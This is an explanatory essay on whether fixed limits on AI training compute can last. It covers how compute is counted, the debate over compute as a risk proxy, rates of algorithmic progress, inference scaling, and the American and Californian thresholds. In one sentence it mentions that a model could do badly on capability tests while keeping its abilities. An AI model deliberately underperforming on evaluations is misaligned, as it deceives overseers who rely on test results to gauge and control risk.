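# Can Fixed Limits on AI Training Compute and Training Length Last?

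## What a compute ceiling is and why one is chosen

A compute ceiling is a single numerical limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers and campaigners have written ceilings into draft treaties. Governments have mostly preferred a milder threshold, which lets developers train larger systems but gives them extra duties if they do. Both are based on the observation that, over the past fifteen years, the most capable AI systems have usually been the ones that took the most computation to train. Both also share a weakness, because the number stays fixed while computers get cheaper, training methods improve and AI systems become more valuable to their owners.

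### Counting the computation

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs many examples through the network and slightly adjusts the parameters each time to improve the outputs. Each arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled.

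In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, ten thousand of these chips would have to run at full speed for a year without interruption to reach 10^26 FLOP, a common figure in AI policy. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is a tenth as much.

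For a language model, the total follows from two quantities that the developer picks in advance:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the six by counting operations. Processing one token uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds four more. A model with a trillion parameters and about 17 trillion tokens of text therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. Half the parameters and twice the text would give the same total, a trade-off that *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024)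 takes directly from the formula. A limit on compute therefore restricts the product of N and D but lets the developer choose the balance between them.

The rule is an approximation for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. A second, hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include both methods. In one worked example, the Commission assumes that a model used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed, which comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

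How strict a compute limit is depends on which stages of training it counts. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning (further training of a pretrained model) usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. European law counts every stage that is meant to improve the model before release. The same number can therefore be a stricter limit under one rule than under another, and the difference grows as developers use more compute in the later stages.

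Running the finished model also takes computation, called inference compute. By the reasoning behind the factor of six, each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^15 FLOP to write a thousand-token answer, one fifty-billionth of the training run above. Fifty such answers for each of a billion people would use as much compute as that run, and a model that reasons at length before it replies would reach that total with fewer answers. None of this counts towards a training limit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British regimes and found no provisions on inference in any of them.

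### Ceilings and reporting thresholds

A compute ceiling forbids training runs that use more than a set amount of compute, while a reporting threshold allows them but attaches duties, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities or guarding it against theft. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, draw the same distinction between "strict" and "regulated" thresholds in proposed international agreements. A single scheme can have both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes tiered proposals in which duties begin at a lower amount of compute and a near-total ban begins at a higher one.

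Nearly all laws so far use reporting thresholds, including the European Union's at 10^25 FLOP and the American one, since revoked, at 10^26. Their history is therefore only indirect evidence about ceilings, partly because a mistake has worse consequences under a ceiling. If a reporting threshold covers a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on tests, whereas a ceiling at the same level would stop anyone from building it. A legislature can therefore accept a cruder measure for a reporting threshold than it could easily defend for a ceiling.

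Heim and Koessler accept this. They hold that requirements based on crude measures of risk should be reversible and impose little burden, and that the stricter the requirement, the higher the threshold should be. They would relax this principle for a threshold so high that it affects only a few rich companies. Even so, people who cite their paper in favour of a ceiling overstate its support for one.

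### Why compute

The most important reason to base a ceiling on compute is timing. A ban on training has to apply before training starts, when there is no model to test, and compute is one of the few relevant facts known by then. Large runs cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them closely. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30 per cent, partly because some developers must make them before the run is over. Tests of what a model can do come too late. So does "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for better methods so that models from different years can be compared, because calculating it requires measuring how well the finished model performs.

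Outsiders can also check compute, in principle. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that data and algorithms can be copied freely, while a big training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a large building and a lot of electricity, and that a handful of firms dominate production of the chips. A cloud company can see how much computing a customer has used without reading the customer's code or data. In practice, little of this checking happens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the three jurisdictions it examined, including the European Union and the United States, all relied on figures reported by developers themselves. That may be enough for a regulator who wants notifications, but a ceiling without outside checks would depend on developers to report their own compute honestly.

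Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024, and for a run of 10^25 FLOP about $7 million. A university group or a small company will not exceed such a threshold by accident, so a high threshold spares small developers without an explicit exemption. Transformer's 2024 article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* responds to critics of compute thresholds by arguing that if regulators dropped the threshold and tested every new model for dangerous abilities, only the largest companies could afford to comply.

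These conveniences matter mainly because compute is related to what a model can do. Kaplan and colleagues found that prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, falls smoothly as compute (C) rises. When the developer divides the compute well between parameters and text, loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, so ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 per cent. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached around 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Risk is related to compute even less directly, because it also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler concede that the links from compute to loss, loss to ability and ability to risk are all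 loose, which leaves compute "a very crude proxy".

Proponents of a compute ceiling value training compute as a proxy for capability because it is hard to cheat. Training with less compute produces a weaker model if the developer uses the same methods, but a developer can stay under a limit on test scores by having the model do badly on the test while keeping its abilities.

### The dispute over the link to risk

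Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is too loosely linked to risk to justify any fixed threshold. She calls the relationship "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and notes that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another figure.

Part of her evidence comes from a public leaderboard of open models. Over two years, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to about 77 per cent. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, scored lower than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. The European Commission gives an example of a model with 600 million parameters that used more compute (1.3 × 10^23 FLOP) than one with 3.8 billion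 (7.5 × 10^22), because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text. A small model that beats a bigger one may therefore have used plenty of compute. The leaderboard does show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to ability. Better data and methods surely explain some of the rise in scores, but we can't tell how much from the leaderboard.

Her stronger point is that longer reasoning, better prompting, and access to tools and search can improve a model after pretraining as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while adding little or nothing to the compute count. Hooker also doubts that anyone can say in advance which abilities will appear at which scale, because the smooth scaling curves describe prediction loss and often rest on fewer than a hundred models. She argues that fixed cutoffs work well for measures that hardly change from year to year, such as birth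 weight, which doctors can use to decide which babies need extra care.

Heim and Koessler reply that she raises relevant problems but misjudges what the thresholds are for. They argue that a first filter only has to pick out the few models worth examining, and that the examination can then assess their risk more accurately. They also expected the link between compute and ability to weaken gradually, and thought improvements after pretraining were unlikely to let a model match one trained with several generations' more compute. They concede that nobody knows at what level of compute danger begins, so regulators are setting the number as a precaution and should expect to revise it as they learn more.

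Heim and Koessler are closer to Hooker on remedies than their tone suggests. Heim and Koessler would keep compute as the first step, use capability tests to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt, exempt models that prove harmless, and have regulators update the threshold. Hooker would accept compute as one part of an index of several measures, provided that governments specify how to count it and which risks they mean to address. She would replace the fixed threshold with one that moves to select the top 5 to 10 per cent of each year's models for scrutiny, much as the European Union defines poverty relative to the median income. They still disagree about whether compute alone should be enough to trigger scrutiny. Heim and Koessler think it should, because the better measures are not available until the model has been built.

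Neither remedy works for a ceiling. Tests of ability require a trained model, but a ceiling is meant to stop anyone from training it. A limit set at a moving percentile rises as the largest models grow, so it would never constrain anyone. A ceiling therefore has to rely on the part of Heim and Koessler's programme that depends most on politics, an authority that revises the number in time.

Two years later, Ansari judged that training compute does not determine capability at the frontier, because so much now happens at inference, but still considered the thresholds a useful first screen. That seems a fair verdict on the exchange. Hooker was right about where things were heading, and although thresholds can still work as a filter despite this, it is much less clear that they can work as a ban.

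### How a fixed number ages

A fixed limit can have four outcomes. It is kept if the same figure still binds the people it was meant for. It is moved if the authority behind it raises or lowers it. It is bypassed if it formally remains in force but developers get what it was meant to withhold by another route. It is dropped if the authority repeals it or lets it lapse. One limit may go through several of these in turn. A limit that is kept has not necessarily succeeded, since a number that nobody has reason to cross will last indefinitely.

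Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways to bypass a training threshold and still build a highly capable model: fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, enlarge a model already trained, or spend more compute on inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example of the last method, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that samples many answers and reasons for longer. A developer might use any of these methods to escape the rule or simply because it is good engineering, but the effect on the limit is the same.

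A fixed compute limit can become outdated in two opposite ways. As computing gets cheaper, the limit covers too many systems, and the natural response is to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the $70 million run of 2024 will cost about $7 million in 2031, and the limit will affect developers its drafters never had in mind. Something similar has already happened at a lower level of compute. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and by the time that article appeared, over 200 had.

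As methods improve, developers can reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed ceiling misses dangerous systems. Lowering the ceiling would catch more of them, but it would also cover still more small developers and, under a ban, give inspectors more to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden computing sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. An authority could therefore reasonably argue for lowering the ceiling, raising it, or perhaps leaving it alone.

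As AI models become more useful, obeying a ceiling means giving up more, which adds to the pressure on it. Suppose the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP and a developer would like to train at 10^26. At 2024 prices, the larger run costs about $63 million more. If the larger model would bring in only an extra $50 million, the ceiling costs the developer nothing, because the run wasn't worth making. If it would bring in an extra $1 billion, obeying the ceiling costs the developer $937 million. Cheaper chips also add to the pressure. At a tenth of the price, the larger run costs only about $6 million more, so it would be worth making even for an extra $50 million. For governments, the stakes may be medical or military, and they are higher when a rival isn't bound by the ceiling.

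A reporting threshold, by contrast, becomes easier to comply with as a model becomes more useful. The tests and paperwork cost roughly the same whatever the model earns, so the developer of a more useful model can more easily pay for them and carry on. A reporting threshold could therefore last when a ceiling set at the same amount of compute would fail.

Better methods also improve the systems that developers can legally train. The pressure on a ceiling depends on the gap between the best permitted system and the best possible one. It would be greatest if ten times the compute made possible something that no method could achieve under the ceiling, and slight if permitted systems already did most of what people want.

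## Frontier models of 2026 trained with under 10^26 operations

A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, released in 2026. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of them with less than that. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same that day. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he added that some of these models had advanced the frontier, that some had used far less than 10^26 FLOP, and that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude. Kaplan and McCandlish are the first two names on the 2020 scaling laws paper, which tied the progress of language models to compute. McCandlish now considers compute a poorer guide to the pace of the frontier than people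 had expected, and he credits much of the recent gain to better algorithms.

"Most" allows exceptions, and a company has reasons to advertise its efficiency. But AI companies usually keep these figures from competitors, and Anthropic has used the disclosure to argue for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of its models.

Willison (2025) reported on his blog in March 2025 that, according to Anthropic, the company's earlier model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic also said that future models would be much bigger. They may have been, but most of the 2026 models were still trained with under 10^26 operations.

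Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. The finding comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks how companies train AI models. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last, and another such increase would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. GPT-5 was still the better model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which ranks models on a single scale of capability, gives GPT-4 of March 2023 a score of about 126, GPT-4.5 a score of 137 and GPT-5 a score of 150. GPT-5 thus improved on GPT-4.5 by 13 points in half a year, slightly more than the roughly 11 points that separated GPT-4.5 from GPT-4 after two years.

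OpenAI did this because it was short of chips, not because a rule required it. In the Transformer article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10^27 run would have used about half of them for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Its researchers had also found that further training in reasoning brought comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost. For a while, the shortage had roughly the effect a ceiling would have, and OpenAI responded by finding a cheaper way to make a better model.

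### Measuring algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in methods or data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers usually express it as a yearly factor, g. If g is 3, a capability that takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP to reach this year will take 3 × 10^25 next year and 10^25 the year after. To estimate g, researchers need to know how much compute each model used and how capable it was, measured on a scale that is consistent across years.

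In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho and colleagues measured progress by how well pretrained models predict text, and estimated that training efficiency improved about threefold a year. That estimate leaves out everything developers do to a model after pretraining, a modest omission for the models of the time but a serious one now.

Scores on practical tests would capture the later stages too, but any one test is useful only briefly. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by joining many tests into one scale. As Epoch AI explains the method, each model gets a single number for its capability and each test gets one for its difficulty and another for its slope, meaning how quickly scores climb as models improve:

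expected score = S(slope × (capability − difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from the score for random guessing to 100 per cent. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if other models link their tests. The team fitted the numbers to about 40 tests and 200 models, then combined the capability scores with data on training compute to separate the two sources of improvement.

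Suppose capability rises by p points for every tenfold increase in compute, and by q points a year when compute stays the same. A developer can then cut compute by a factor of 10^(q/p) each year and keep capability the same. Ho and colleagues found a factor of about six, which corresponds to q/p of 0.78, so a year of better methods raised capability almost as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

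Epoch AI concedes that a single number oversimplifies a model, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests without making them better at much else. Such tuning would make g look too high. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a figure between the two estimates in January 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes him as saying that the cost of training a model of given ability falls about fourfold a year, although total spending on training keeps rising.

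The highest estimates are for catching up, or reaching a score that an earlier model has already reached. One analysis grouped models by their score on a public index and tracked how fast the smallest amount of compute used to reach each score level fell over time. The median decline across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. The analyst's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 200-fold.

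A critic objected that the result came mainly from two inefficient models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. The critic argued that their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any competent successor could match them with much less. The analyst recalculated without the two models. The average dropped to 44-fold but the median stayed at 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim.

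A second, stronger objection was that estimates at individual score levels ranged from 1.15-fold to more than 19,000-fold a year, which suggests that the method is very sensitive to which models fall at each level. Later models may also have seen more of the test questions in training, and they tend to reason for longer, so some of the computation apparently saved in training is instead done when the models are used. The analyst accepted that no single figure from the method deserves confidence.

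The analyst and the critic still agreed that threefold is too low for catching up. The critic forecast that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model from September 2025, would fall 13-fold within a year, from about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to 3 × 10^23. The analyst also thought this drop quite likely. Sixty-fold looks to me like the top of the plausible range, but something above tenfold is hard to dismiss.

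### How fast a fixed ceiling erodes

These rates say how long a fixed number keeps its meaning. After t years, a run at the ceiling produces what would have taken g^t times as much compute when the ceiling was set. The ceiling has lost a factor of ten when g^t = 10, which gives

t = 1 / log10(g)

| Yearly factor g | What the estimate measures | Years to lose a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Text prediction by pretrained models | 2.1 |
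| 6 | Test scores of frontier models (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 |
| 16 | Catching up with an earlier model, median | 0.8 |
| 60 | Catching up with an earlier model, average | 0.6 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a legislature that set a ceiling of 10^26 operations would have to lower it to 10^25 after about 15 months to keep excluding the same capability. It would have to lower it again to 10^24 after two and a half years, which is less time than many statutes take to pass.

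Which row applies depends on whether anyone has already trained a model above the ceiling. The catching-up rates fit best if such a model exists, in another country or from before the ban, because developers under the ceiling then know that the capability is possible, may know how it was done, and can train models on the bigger model's answers. If the ceiling has bound everyone from the start, the sixfold figure is closer, because there is no stronger model to copy. Even that may be too fast, because Ho and colleagues measured it in years when developers were free to train ever larger models and learn from the results. A ceiling that everyone obeyed would probably slow the progress that erodes it, but nobody has measured by how much.

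Cheaper chips reduce the dollar cost further. A run of 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. If the compute needed for the same capability fell sixfold each year, it would be a thirty-sixth as much two years later. Each operation would also cost about half as much if the long-run trend in chip prices held, bringing the total to about $1 million. Inspectors would then have to worry about far more people than the handful of companies that could afford the original run.

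### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Some of the recent gains come from reinforcement learning, which isn't included in a count of pretraining operations. Developers often train models on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Models trained this way learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do better when they can reason at greater length.

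OpenAI's models show how much capability can improve with little change in pretraining loss. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scores 128 on Epoch AI's scale. o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, came out seven months later and scores 142. o3 followed four months after that and scores 147. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, citing Kaplan's post, reports that pretraining loss barely changed across the three. A ceiling that counted only pretraining would have treated them as nearly identical.

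According to Epoch AI, the best scores began to improve 90 per cent faster in April 2024, about when companies turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's separate analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, found that after a one-off jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. Epoch AI can't say how much of the change came from reinforcement learning itself, because developers began to train models more heavily on tasks and to let them reason for longer within the same few months.

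A ceiling could count reinforcement learning, since it happens before release and the developer knows how much compute it took. Inference compute is more awkward. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that it threatens the whole approach of governing AI by training compute. He draws on earlier studies which suggest that ten times the inference compute often improves a model as much as three to ten times the pretraining compute, and he adopts a rule of thumb:

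effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual compute on each problem, or four orders of magnitude more, the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model then performs about as well as one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A developer could therefore train with a hundredth of the compute that a 10^26 ceiling permits and still get performance well above what the ceiling was meant to allow.

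Ord gives two reasons why this is harder than it sounds. First, many techniques stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute, and raising that limit takes real research work. Researchers were raising it quickly when he wrote, and OpenAI had shown that o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. Second, the gains vary by task. Longer reasoning helps most where someone can check the solution or where a person would need a long time to work it out, and least where the answer depends on intuition.

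Making up for less training at inference time also takes a lot of compute, so a ceiling on training compute still has some force. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP on 17 tokens of text per parameter would have about 100 billion parameters. A thousand-token answer would take it 2 × 10^14 FLOP, and 10,000 times that is 2 × 10^18. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP at the same ratio would have about 32 times as many parameters and would need only 6 × 10^15 FLOP for a direct answer of the same quality. The small model would therefore use around 300 times as much compute per answer. Because it saves nearly 10^27 FLOP of training, its developer would use less compute in total up to about 500 million answers, and more after that.

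Half a billion answers is more than enough for designing a weapon, breaking into networks or doing AI research, though far too few for a popular product. A training ceiling may therefore delay cheap mass use of a capability while doing little to limit the narrow uses that most worry its supporters.

Ord considers adding inference to the compute count but sees serious problems with it. He writes that current rules identify dangerous objects, whereas a count that included inference would depend on what each user did with the object. He tentatively proposes a two-part threshold, which would cover any system with more than 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and any system above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose developer had trained it to benefit from long reasoning. He admits that this makes the rule more complicated and its boundaries less clear. It might still work as a reporting threshold, but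 as a ceiling it would now effectively limit nearly every serious new model to 10^24 FLOP, because training for long reasoning has become standard.

Developers can also spend inference compute during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played 25,000 games against itself, using a slow search through possible moves to play better than it could without searching. DeepMind then trained the program to reach the same conclusions without the search, which gave the next round of search a better starting point. A language-model developer might similarly have a model reason at length, train it to give the resulting answers directly, and repeat. Ord thinks this could produce explosive growth in capability. A rule that counts every stage of training would include this compute if it also counted the compute used to generate training material, but a rule limited to pretraining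 would miss it.

There was some reason to expect these gains to run out. The 2025 Transformer article cites Epoch AI researchers who thought that compute for post-training, the stages after pretraining, could not keep growing at its current rate for much more than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the length of tasks that AI models can complete, likewise predicted a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. At Anthropic, at least, the slowdown had not arrived by autumn 2026.

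### The speed-up at Anthropic in 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed researchers and examined internal data on training compute and unreleased models' test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that since October 2025 the company had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI scale, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

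The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Training compute may well still have kept growing at its old pace and contributed as much as before. METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

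The doubling is uncertain. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the scale may exaggerate real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that an analysis of models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic also cut from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

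Even the lower figure matters for a ceiling, because all of the extra speed must come from something other than faster growth in compute. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress, and larger training runs and more spending on data for the rest. If total progress doubles while the rest contributes what it did before, the contribution of algorithms must grow by a factor of 2.25 to 2.7. Starting from sixfold a year, a ceiling would then lose a factor of ten in about half a year instead of 1.3 years. With the figure of 1.4 for all developers, it would take nine or ten months. This rough calculation uses uncertain inputs and assumes that test scores rise in step with the logarithm of effective compute, but it suggests that the table above, which rests on data from 2025 and earlier, may already overstate how long fixed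 ceilings can last.

### What still takes a lot of compute

Anthropic's Claude Mythos is the best recent evidence that better methods can't completely replace compute. If they could, a compute ceiling would restrain nobody. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes draft announcements in which Anthropic said Mythos was larger than its Opus models, which had been its most powerful. In the drafts, Anthropic also reported "dramatically higher scores" in programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity, and called the model very expensive to run.

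It is unclear how much of the jump came from size. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the model, quotes Anthropic's explanation that the gains it could identify came from human research, which it would not describe in detail. The analysis also names a scale-up of training compute as another likely factor. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, raises the possibility that an unusually large increase in compute caused the jump and that Anthropic could not sustain such increases. Kaplan's "most" allows for exceptions, and Mythos could easily be one. If so, a ceiling of 10^26 would have allowed most of the year's Claude models but blocked Mythos, the one that alarmed people.

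A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP might not have stopped a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP for long. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, an equivalent model would fit under the ceiling after about seven months, provided that somebody could find the better methods without first building the larger model. The wait could be much longer, because some abilities have appeared only past a certain scale, as arithmetic did in GPT-3, and a developer who may not train at that scale cannot observe them.

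The companies have not behaved as if large runs were obsolete, either. The Transformer article calls the dip in pretraining a pause caused by a chip shortage and a temporary supply of cheaper improvements. You's forecast was for a new pretraining run of 10^27 operations, but not before 2027. A ceiling would constrain a company that has used up the easy gains from reinforcement learning and has a new data centre ready much more than the 2025 shortage constrained OpenAI.

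Researchers also use compute to find better algorithms. They test many training recipes on a small scale before they commit to a large run, and You describes companies as "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments". McCandlish has doubts about training compute as a measure, but he calls computing resources an important foundation of AI research. METR saw no clear shortage of compute for training or experiments that would hold Anthropic back over the following year, though it changed its mind about such bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

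A ceiling on each training run does not limit this research compute. A company with 10^27 FLOP available and a ceiling of 10^26 can still run a thousand experiments of 10^24 each. It may even run more experiments than it would without the ceiling, because it needs another use for the compute it can't put into one large model, and each success lets it get more out of the compute the ceiling allows.

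Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting the total compute that a company spends on improving capabilities. This would constrain the experiments that produce algorithmic progress as well as the size of the final training run. However, someone would have to decide which of a company's thousands of computing jobs count as capabilities work, and the company would have a strong incentive to describe them as something else. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than let work that speeds up AI progress escape the limit.

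## The American threshold of 10^26 operations

President Biden introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy in October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, this was the first working example of a compute threshold. Any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations had to tell the federal government about the training run, the results of its safety tests, and who held the finished model's parameters. The order required companies to report these training runs but did not prohibit them.

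The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners of computing clusters had to report any that could perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The White House did not publish a derivation of 10^26, but the figure was just above the training compute of every model then on the market. Outside estimates put GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Companies therefore did not have to report on models they were already selling, and the duties would begin with the next generation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer would get from GPT-4's level to 10^26 in about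 a year.

The Secretary of Commerce could replace the number and had to keep it up to date. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports and kept 10^26 as the threshold for models, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok 3, released the following month, was the first released model above the threshold. The federal threshold ended before any released model was known to have crossed it, so it is weak evidence about whether such a number would last under pressure.

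In its last days, the Biden administration had also used 10^26 in an export framework that required licences to send the parameters of certain closed models abroad. Trump's Commerce Department abandoned that framework in May 2025. By then, state lawmakers had taken up the threshold.

### California adopts the number

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models that used the federal compute threshold. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the state's Government Operations Agency could set new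 compute thresholds by regulation from 2027, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26, so the money test decided which models were covered. The compute needed to meet that test would also have risen as chips got cheaper. By 2031, $100 million would have bought about ten times as much, enough to train a model with 10^27 operations without meeting the test.

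Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener with the same compute threshold.

The California Legislature's statute *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. European law also counts the computation used to generate training data, but the California definition does not mention it. If a developer used a huge model to generate training data for a smaller one, only the smaller model's own training would clearly count towards its total.

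Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a short description of it on release, report critical safety incidents to the state and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law sets heavier duties for "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments for each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the dangers of using such models internally. Only these companies face the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

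Legislators added the revenue test late. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, they amended the bill to add a $100 million revenue test alongside the compute threshold to avoid overburdening startups. A later analysis by the committee lists further concessions to the bill's opponents. The bill's backers raised the revenue figure to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and removed the state Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation who was covered.

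| Measure | Money test beside 10^26 | Who could change the number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | None | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked, January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | Training cost over $100 million | Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| SB 53, earlier version | Revenue over $100 million for large developers | Attorney General | Amended before passage |
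| SB 53, as signed | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature, on yearly advice | In force since January 2026 |

Each concession left fewer people able to change the number quickly. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions once a year and sends recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to pass a new statute to change them. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Those criteria favour keeping compute in the definition, whatever figure the department recommends.

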